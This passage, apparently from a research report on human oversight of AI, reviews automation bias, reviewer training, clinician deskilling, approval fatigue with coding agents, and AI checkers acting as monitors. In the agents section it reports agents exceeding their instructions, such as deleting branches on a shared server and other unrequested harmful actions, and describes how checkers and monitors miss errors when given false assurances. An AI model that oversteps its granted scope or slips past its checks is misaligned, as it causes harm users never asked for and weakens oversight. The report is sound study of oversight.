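The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. *Is That Clear?* reports that Kim and others found that explanations increased people's reliance on a model, while sources helped them reject more of its wrong answers. Each source has to open at the right passage, because a hurried reviewer may take a long list of references as proof in itself. Only Palod's small experiment supports showing the strongest alternative, and that support is weak. Bansal and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first. Neither team studied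 a display that named the test that would settle the matter, such as a scan. That would give the doctor something to do besides weighing two arguments.

The row on missing data covers the error that readers are worst at finding, but the system can't fill it in reliably on its own, because a model that overlooked the nurse's note may also leave it out of that row. Ordinary software can list unused documents more reliably by comparing the patient's record with the documents that the answer cites. The doctor could then open the note from a short list without having to suspect that it mattered.

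A second model could also look for gaps in the argument. Park and colleagues found that models, like people, were worse at spotting omissions than other errors. In their tests, a model caught 31% of the omissions when given a general request to find errors and 79% when given a description of each type of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of sound traces in both cases. When told to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound traces, so many false alarms that the doctor would soon stop reading the warnings.

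The list of unused documents can also be too long to help. A patient with a long history may have hundreds, and listing them all would hide the nurse's note as effectively as the original summary did. The hospital could limit the list to documents from the current visit and put it above the argument for pneumonia, so that the doctor sees the note before she reads reasons to dismiss it.

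## Preparing reviewers and giving them reasons to check

A screen that puts the nurse's note first helps only if the doctor reads the note. Organisations also try to change reviewers' behaviour and working conditions. These remedies are often cheaper than rebuilding software, but there is less evidence that they work, and much of it comes from simulator studies of students.

### Practising on the machine's failures

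General AI courses warn people that AI makes mistakes. The 44 physicians in Qazi's trial had taken 20 hours of such training, and wrong advice still misled them. Training could instead let reviewers see mistakes made by the system they use.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and suggested a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half the students also saw it fail during training, when it raised no alarm for two of ten faults.

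In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one real failure apparently had about the same effect as the training.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent looked at the instruments more often in quiet periods, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely when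 the alarm was silent. A doctor who has practised on cases where the system failed to warn of an allergy may therefore be no better at doubting its diagnosis of pneumonia, so training has to include each kind of failure that matters.

Practice in looking at the relevant information may not be enough either. A fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes similar cases, in which people discounted the contradictory information or looked at it without taking it in. The study also found that an aid's failure affected how people used it more than a run of good results did.

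The groups in Bahner's experiment had only about a dozen students each. The test took place on the same day as the training, so nobody knows whether the effect would last for months. The experiment didn't measure whether students who had seen failures rejected more correct diagnoses, which is the obvious way for this training to backfire. A hospital would also have to collect real errors from its own system, and collect new ones when an update changes what the system gets wrong.

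Briefing reviewers about automation errors takes few resources, but it may reduce only some of those errors. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka gave 144 students one of three sets of instructions before they flew the simulator. She told the first group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and the second that they must. She also told the third group to check, and explained how to avoid omission errors (missing problems the aid doesn't flag) and commission errors (following its wrong instructions). Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the third group did clearly better, and it still followed 43% of them. The briefing did not reduce omission errors, and adding "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error.

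*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". A ten-minute briefing on the two errors is probably worth giving, but an organisation that relies on it, or on a reminder to verify, should expect reviewers to miss many errors.

### Having to answer for the decision

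In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tried to give that responsibility back by telling some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, either overall or on one part of the task. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as tracking or speed, did not have this effect.

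It matters what people are held accountable for. A hospital that questions its doctors about waiting times but never about diagnoses is holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

Airline pilots did not respond in the same way. Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick found in a 1998 study that imposing accountability made no significant difference to pilots' performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said that they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation found after the event, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Students in a laboratory have little at stake until somebody tells them they must explain themselves, whereas pilots already answer for their passengers. If that is the reason for the difference, more accountability may do little for doctors and judges. (Money may have a similar limit, since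 reward and feedback together raised the rejection of wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles but left most of them accepted.)

Accountability can also push reviewers towards the machine. Suppose a doctor expects five times as much blame for a mistake she makes by overriding the system as for one she makes by following it. If p is the chance that the system is wrong, overriding is safer for her only when

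p × blame for following > (1 − p) × blame for overriding

which here means that p has to exceed 83%. With equal blame, she would override at anything above 50%. A doctor who is 70% sure that the system has missed a clot would then send the man home, and her decision would be easy to defend. No experiment has measured how often this happens in hospitals. Sánchez classes a related idea, that AI will lead doctors to order more defensive tests, as an untested hypothesis. But Albright's bail data, in which lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, are consistent with it.

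In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability and found that being accountable makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before deciding that they will answer to someone who is well informed, whose view they don't know, and who cares more about how they reached the decision than about the result. People who know their audience's view tend to agree with it, so a department head who has publicly praised the new system is a poor choice to review overrides of it.

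This suggests asking doctors for a reason whether they accept or reject the output, and having a colleague discuss a random sample of both. If only rejections need a reason, doctors will probably reject less, as the online workers in Beck's study did when rejecting took an extra step. At one minute per case, writing reasons takes about 17 hours per 1,000 cases. The reasons stop being useful when doctors start pasting in a stock phrase such as "agree with AI, clinically consistent".

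### Adding a second person

If two people each independently catch half of the errors, only a quarter get past both. Skitka's second experiment also tested whether two people catch more errors than one, comparing 48 students flying alone with 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot worked through multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. Both were equally responsible for watching the instruments.

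The second person made no significant difference. Across all conditions, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two people had each missed 31% of events independently, only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six, would have been missed by both. With 48 crews, a small benefit could have gone undetected, but a drop that large should have been visible. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study found the same errors in two-person crews of real pilots, though it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

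One explanation is social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Each person can reasonably think somebody else will notice. This can cancel the benefit of adding a second reviewer. If one reviewer alone catches 50% of errors, and sharing the job lowers each person's rate to 29%, the two together still catch only about 50%. Another explanation may be that second reviewers have other work to do. The co-pilots had sums to do, and a senior doctor who countersigns a junior's work usually has her own patients.

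A second reviewer can do harm even if she works hard. If a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and each reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees and wrongly changes 2% of right answers, one reviewer corrects 25 errors and introduces 19. Two independent reviewers, either of whom can change the output, correct about 37 and introduce about 38, so the second cancels the small gain from the first. Sending the cases they disagree on to a third person or a further test would prevent this.

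When two people review a case, the second should judge it without seeing the first one's decision, and the software should record each judgement separately, so that neither can assume the other did the work. Two radiologists read each mammogram in roughly this way in many European screening programmes. This doubles the work of reviewing, which is hard to justify except in dangerous cases. If both reviewers have read the machine's answer first, it may still mislead them in the same way.

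### Workload, session length and quotas

Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with checking, so giving reviewers fewer things to do at once is a natural remedy. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about inattentive workers who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right.

It is less clear how long a person should review without a break. The laboratory work that Bainbridge cited suggests about half an hour. But Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such limit in practice in a randomised trial in English breast screening, published in *JAMA* in 2016. Two people read each batch of mammograms, normally in the same order, so both might be tired when they reached the same women. For half the batches, the second reader worked in reverse order. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the readers found cancer in 0.88%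 when the order was reversed and 0.87% when it was not, and they did not find fewer cancers as a session went on.

These readers had to judge every image for themselves, whereas people in the laboratory studies waited for a rare signal. Approving a machine's output falls between the two, and it becomes more like waiting for a rare signal as the machine improves. A hospital could find out whether its own doctors become less vigilant during a session by comparing how many errors they correct early and late. If the rate falls, rotating reviewers between checking and other work would be sensible, though there is little direct evidence for rotation in AI review. Rotation may also make reviewers slower to notice that the system has changed, because someone who reviews for only an hour a day sees fewer cases in a row.

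The time available per case is easier to plan. If a system produces 240 assessments a day and a proper check takes four minutes, the office needs 16 hours of review. One official working eight hours has at most two minutes for each check. The experiments on time pressure had mixed results, so the share of errors she would miss is unknown. But the office can see beforehand that it has too few staff for the check its policy describes, and it can hire a second official or send her fewer cases. A daily quota reduces the time for each case, as it did for the Robodebt staff, although that scheme had other faults too.

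### Whether people lose the skill to check

Training and extra time help little if reviewers can no longer do the task themselves. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was used. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies,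 yet their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove it.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advising caution about blaming AI alone.

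The study's figures give another reason for doubt. With the AI switched on, the same centres had a detection rate of 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the AI. Randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that such tools add about 8 percentage points, so the rate would be expected to be about 36%. Either the doctors had become worse both with and without the AI, or something else had changed for all the patients.

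Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma, though long enough to get used to waiting for a marker on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest a milder explanation, in which doctors move their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating".

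Sánchez's review treats the Polish study as the only direct evidence, but two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it at the start improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system.

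Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table's percentages can be compared within a row but not between the two countries.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
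|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last columns. The apparent gain among inexperienced doctors almost disappeared after adjusting for differences between doctors, because three with below-average rates did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a loss somewhat smaller than the Polish one remains possible. Both results could also be right. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which suggests that any loss was mostly in less serious growths. The Norwegian count starts at 5 mm, so it would miss a loss among the smallest growths.

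van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The Polish study is awkward for the first proposal. Its doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more practice than any hospital would schedule, and if they lost skill, this did not protect them. Practice may work better if somebody tells the doctors afterwards what they missed.

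Switching AI off so that doctors can practise without it can leave more adenomas undetected. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities that adopted AI. If a hospital switched the AI off for one examination in ten, about four more patients in every 1,000 would leave with an undetected adenoma. Practising on recorded examinations avoids this but takes up doctors' time.

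Separate records are cheap to keep, but it takes a long time to detect a drop in performance from them. A doctor who normally finds adenomas in 28% of unaided examinations could, by chance, find them in anywhere from 19% to 37% of a set of 100, so a real drop of 6 points would be visible only across a whole department or over several years.

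## Supervising AI agents that carry out long tasks

An AI agent is a reasoning system that also acts, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. Its overseer has much more to check than a doctor reviewing a diagnosis, who has one answer to review and knows that nothing will happen until she accepts it. A programmer might ask an agent to add a payment page to a website, then either approve each action as the agent proposes it or come back an hour later to inspect changes in forty files.

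*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why supervising agents is hard. An agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. To judge one action, the overseer has to remember what the agent is trying to do and what it has already done. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished and so has a reason to approve the agent's actions.

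An early error can also affect every later step. Suppose a hospital's agent misreads micrograms as milligrams while compiling a patient's medication list. The dose calculation, the draft prescription and the letter to the family doctor will then all contain the same error, so a doctor who compares them will find no discrepancy. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and no later step corrects a mistake, a task of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no error.

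### Inspecting finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people inspect an agent's finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several had not realised they weren't checking properly until something visibly failed. Then 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code had to pass an automatic check before they could hand it in. The researchers told them this check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

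The researchers decided beforehand what the agent would produce. Each person got six tasks. Two had correct code, and two had a visible failure, where the code failed the check and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect, where the code passed the check but broke a written requirement. For example, the code for a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

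People readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 tasks where people missed the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

Few of them simply trusted the agent. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required check, but much of what they did could not have revealed the defect.

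| What people did about the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different, plausible problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, people never ran a check specific to the task's requirements. In the billing task, entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not have exposed it. People recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence of it in front of them. They had more trouble thinking of what could be wrong, which is also why readers of a reasoning trace miss omissions.

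Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference does not show that slowing people down would help.

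The share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, the researchers showed participants how their first solutions had done on a fuller test. One participant said this "made me think that there might be a trap". The feedback probably helped, but 51% is likely too high for ordinary work, where nobody has just told programmers what they missed.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is what one would expect if a single success restores people's trust, but only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

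Half of the code that passed the automatic check in this experiment was wrong. A good agent makes silent errors less often, which gives people less reason to look for them. Real programs are also far longer than one function. However, one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

### Approval fatigue

A person who approves every action an AI agent takes can stop a mistake before it does any damage, but may stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by the AI company Anthropic, calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of the requests.

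By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. OpenAI found the same habit among internal users of its agent, Codex. A "sizable minority" let it run any command beginning with "python", which allows it to do almost anything.

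Careful supervisors can have a high approval rate, because if 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, they should approve 97% of them. A better test of oversight is how people respond to a harmful request. Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Once in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

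Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve them from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer might read more carefully when a command could delete her company's database. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automatic checker. But even if programmers at work refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve most of them.

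People who stop approving individual actions may supervise in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier, found that experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

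This could mean that experienced users follow the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. But some of the new interruptions may replace refusals, because users who don't approve each action can't stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The figures also don't show whether people interrupt at the right moments.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

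Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people must supervise agents as the agents run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand. Supervision requires attention, an understanding of the situation and skill in the task, and they argue that working with agents as currently designed weakens all three. Some steps of this argument have much stronger support than others.

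| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| People approve agents' actions without close attention | Data on agents, including studies of programmers who assume that code is right if it passes its tests |
| People who only monitor a system lose track of it and lose the skill to take over | Data on older automation and on medicine, applied to agents by analogy |
| Using AI weakens critical thinking | Users' own reports, and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, applied to oversight by analogy |
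| Agents trained on careless approvals learn to produce work that people approve carelessly | A proposed mechanism, by analogy with chatbots that learn to flatter their users |

The analogy with older automation is fairly good. When an agent interrupts a programmer after an hour, the programmer is in much the same position as one of Bainbridge's plant monitors who suddenly has to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

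The evidence that today's agents get poor oversight is much stronger than the evidence that overseeing them does lasting harm to people's abilities. Carefully reviewing an agent's work still requires thinking, unlike having AI write an essay. Even among doctors, the evidence on loss of skill is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often handed multi-step tasks to AI were no worse at fixing silent defects than other participants, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

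Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine only have to judge documents, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These points show that adapting will be harder, but they don't rule it out. The rise in interruptions among experienced users may be an early sign that people are adapting.

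Better explanations and records can only partly solve the problem. No screen design can give a tired person a break or an unqualified person the right skills. Explanations can also mislead people, and experiments mostly support this.

The last objection is that developers will make AI so reliable in following human intentions that oversight becomes unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight now, and that training based on people's approval is only as good as the attention they pay when approving. This is a strong argument against dropping oversight today, but it does not settle whether a person should do all the checking, since another system might do some of it better.

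### Asking less often and at better moments

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, five of which are irreversible, such as deleting records or sending money. A person who checks every action for ten seconds spends 33 minutes a day and reads almost nothing properly. Approving only the five irreversible actions would take her ten minutes a day, at two minutes each.

The other 195 then need a different safeguard. One option is to confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes cannot affect anything outside. Another is to keep old versions of every file so that people can undo its changes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives advice on using a second AI to review Codex's requests. It says that if too many routine requests need review, organisations should "fix the boundary first", meaning change what the agent may do freely instead of teaching the reviewing AI to approve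 more. The same change would leave a human reviewer with fewer routine requests to check.

It is hard to decide which actions an agent should get permission for before it proceeds. Anthropic describes an agent that a user had asked to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. In trying to help, the agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A fixed rule against deleting anything on a shared server without permission would have prevented this, but a rule to ask when unsure would not, because the agent did not treat the request as ambiguous.

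People could also review the agent's plan before it starts work. A plan is shorter than the work that follows, and users see it before they lose track of the work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, which suggests that they give plans more thought. However, users may have rejected many plans because they changed their minds about what to build, and nobody planted errors in the plans to see whether users found them. An agent can also depart from a good plan. Reviewing the plan is therefore a good way to catch a misunderstood goal, but it would not have revealed that the billing code ignored refunds.

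Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents should finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once. This lets a reviewer see how the changes fit together, which she cannot do from forty separate requests. It also puts her in the same position as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, so she needs help choosing what to test. A list of requirements that no test has covered would help her more than a message that all tests have passed.

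### A second AI as checker

For most subscribers, a second AI now checks the actions of Anthropic's Claude Code by default. This second AI blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so also requiring their approval would have raised the number blocked to 943.

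Those commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of the checker did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. It missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example because the user had approved something similar before. This earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

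In real sessions, serious harm that the user had not asked for was also less common with the checker (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). This evidence is weaker because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and because users chose which mode to use.

AI checkers also have biases, which depend on the material they are given. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check an AI assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Each recommendation was either correct or broke one requirement, and when a recommendation was wrong, the material always included a customer review that revealed the error. The researchers varied only the procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken, from no trace to a detailed one stating that everything had been verified.

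The models caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the claims in the trace. But detailed traces increased the share of correct recommendations they rejected to 60%, from 39% without a trace. One model's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models changed much less. Longer traces contain more claims, and some models treated any claim they could not confirm as wrong. Some of these false alarms occurred because the reviews did not name the restaurant they were about. Adding the names reduced false alarms a lot, but in three of the models they still rose with more detailed traces.

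False alarms matter because a person usually has to deal with them. If 5% of an agent's outputs are wrong, a checker with these average rates would wrongly reject about 370 of every 1,000 outputs without traces and 570 with them. The person would soon dismiss the checker's warnings with as little scrutiny as she once gave the agent's requests.

False reassurance can make language models miss real problems. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security holes in computer code, with notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely said that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely said that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same lines, the false assurances lowered the share of real holes that models found by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model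 set-ups, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The models could usually spot false assurances when they checked them. When asked to verify each claim separately, one model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During an ordinary audit, it disputed false assurances in only 28% of its answers, but false alarms in 80%. Similarly, the people in *Looks Fine to Me* took a passed check as a sign that they could stop looking.

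These results seem to conflict, since Chen and colleagues found that false claims of verification did not hide errors. The results probably differ because their models were given the review that contradicted the claim, whereas a model refuting an assurance about code has to search the code and establish that something is absent. Agents often make errors of this harder kind.

Telling the models to treat assurances as unproven claims worked well in Liu and Gao's first test, but on new code the gain was smaller and could have been chance. Having the model verify the claims in a separate step before giving its verdict was more reliable. With this step, one model found 66% of the holes despite false assurances, up from 54%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

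An organisation can also limit what the checker reads. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to approve something. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the checker worse at catching actions that went too far.

The person still sets the limits on what the agent may do and decides the cases that the checker refers to her. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar division, in which a second agent approves routine requests and higher-risk ones still wait for a person's approval. Rare requests are less likely to cause fatigue, but they reach someone who has not been following the work, so they should include what the agent was trying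 to do and why the checker objected. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, but given the 13.6% figure, this will probably help only if they do it far more carefully than the testers did.

### Medicine, law and finance

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common. Programmers can run a test in seconds and restore an earlier version of a file, but a hospital cannot take back a drug that a patient has swallowed, and a bank may not recover a payment. It is therefore riskier in medicine and banking to let an agent work freely and inspect the result afterwards, unless the agent only prepares drafts.

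Dangerous actions are harder to recognise in medicine than in computing. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who understands it, but a prescription for an ordinary dose looks the same whether or not the patient's kidneys can cope with it. A checker that sees only the doctor's request and the agent's action could not tell whether the dose was safe. It would need the patient's record, and might then accept an incorrect note that somebody has already checked the kidneys.

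Law and finance have some quick tests, but these can miss defects. A database search can confirm that every case cited in a brief exists, but not that the brief mentions the most important case against it. Accounts can balance and still include a payment to the wrong company.

Professionals have some advantages over the people in these experiments. An experienced doctor knows what usually goes wrong with a medication list, and the advanced programmers' results suggest that such knowledge helps people choose the right check. She may also have only a few consequential actions to approve each day. In the case of the agent that misread micrograms as milligrams, the hospital could have her approve the prescription before it goes to the pharmacy and show her the original entry next to each dose. She could then see the mistake without reading the agent's other steps.

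## Measuring whether the oversight works

Showing the doctor the original entry next to each dose makes a misread unit easy to spot, but the hospital still has to find out whether she does. To do this, it has to decide what counts as an error, establish the right answers, record the doctor's own judgment where possible, plant some errors, calculate rates and act on them. Because this takes work, it is tempting to use figures the software already collects instead.

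### Figures that look like evidence

A high approval rate may only mean that most outputs are right, as with the coding agents. If a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of its outputs. So does a reviewer who rejects every twentieth output without reading it, but she catches only two or three of the errors and rejects about 47 right answers. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could be because the officers were careless or because the system was right about that often.

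A low override rate is just as ambiguous, and it can also reflect managers' instructions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this. In those offices, a low override rate would be little evidence of how well the algorithm or the advisers performed.

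A reviewer who spends eight seconds on a twenty-page record can't have checked it properly, but a longer time per case doesn't prove that the reviewer did. For example, a doctor may spend three minutes rereading the system's argument for pneumonia and never open the nurse's note.

Asking reviewers how much they trust the system doesn't help much in measuring whether oversight works. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how far people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.43, so their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in what they did. Even an accurate answer wouldn't show whether they followed the right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point in a review of 22 studies. People can also report high trust in a system just because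 it tends to agree with them.

### Establishing which outputs were wrong

What counts as an error depends on what the reviewer is there to prevent. A hospital might count a diagnosis as wrong only if it would have led to the wrong treatment, so that doctors can't improve their scores by correcting trivial details.

Unfair outputs are harder to define. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors that a reviewer should detect, but points out that somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness. A welfare office might call a refusal unfair if a similar applicant was accepted, or if the system refuses one ethnic group more often than another. An official who is good at detecting the first kind of unfairness could still miss the second entirely, because a difference between groups does not show up in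 any single file.

The right answer can come from a later event, such as a scan that confirms a clot, or from experts who judge the case afresh. The experts should not see the machine's output or the reviewer's decision, since either could bias them too. If the experts disagree on a case, the hospital should report it separately.

The hospital also has to check outputs that the doctor accepted. Suppose she rejects 40 of 1,000 outputs and is right about 25 of them. The hospital can't calculate her detection rate (d) from this because it doesn't know how many errors she accepted. It then checks a random 200 of the 960 outputs she accepted and finds five wrong, which suggests about 24 wrong among all 960. She has therefore caught about 25 of 49 errors, so d is about 51%. She has also rejected 15 of about 951 correct outputs, a false override rate (f) of about 1.6%.

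The estimate of d is very rough. Finding five errors in 200 is compatible with about 8 to 55 missed errors among the 960, so her true detection rate could be anywhere from 31% to 76%.

### Comparing first judgments with final decisions

These rates don't show whether the system changed the doctor's mind. A doctor who approves the system's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia might have made the same mistake without it. To find out, the hospital has to record her diagnosis before she sees the system's.

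Researchers use several measures of reliance, which are not interchangeable. Acceptance of wrong advice is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, which equals 1 − d if she changes the others to the right answer. Researchers can calculate it without recording her judgment before she sees the output. The switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines along with several related measures, is the share of initial disagreements between the reviewer and the machine in which she switches to the machine's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

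Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, replace the switch fraction with two scores:

relative AI reliance = times she switched to the right answer / cases where she was wrong and the machine was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept the right answer / cases where she was right and the machine was wrong

The table shows why both are needed. It gives invented figures for two doctors who each disagreed with a system on 240 yes-or-no questions.

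| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
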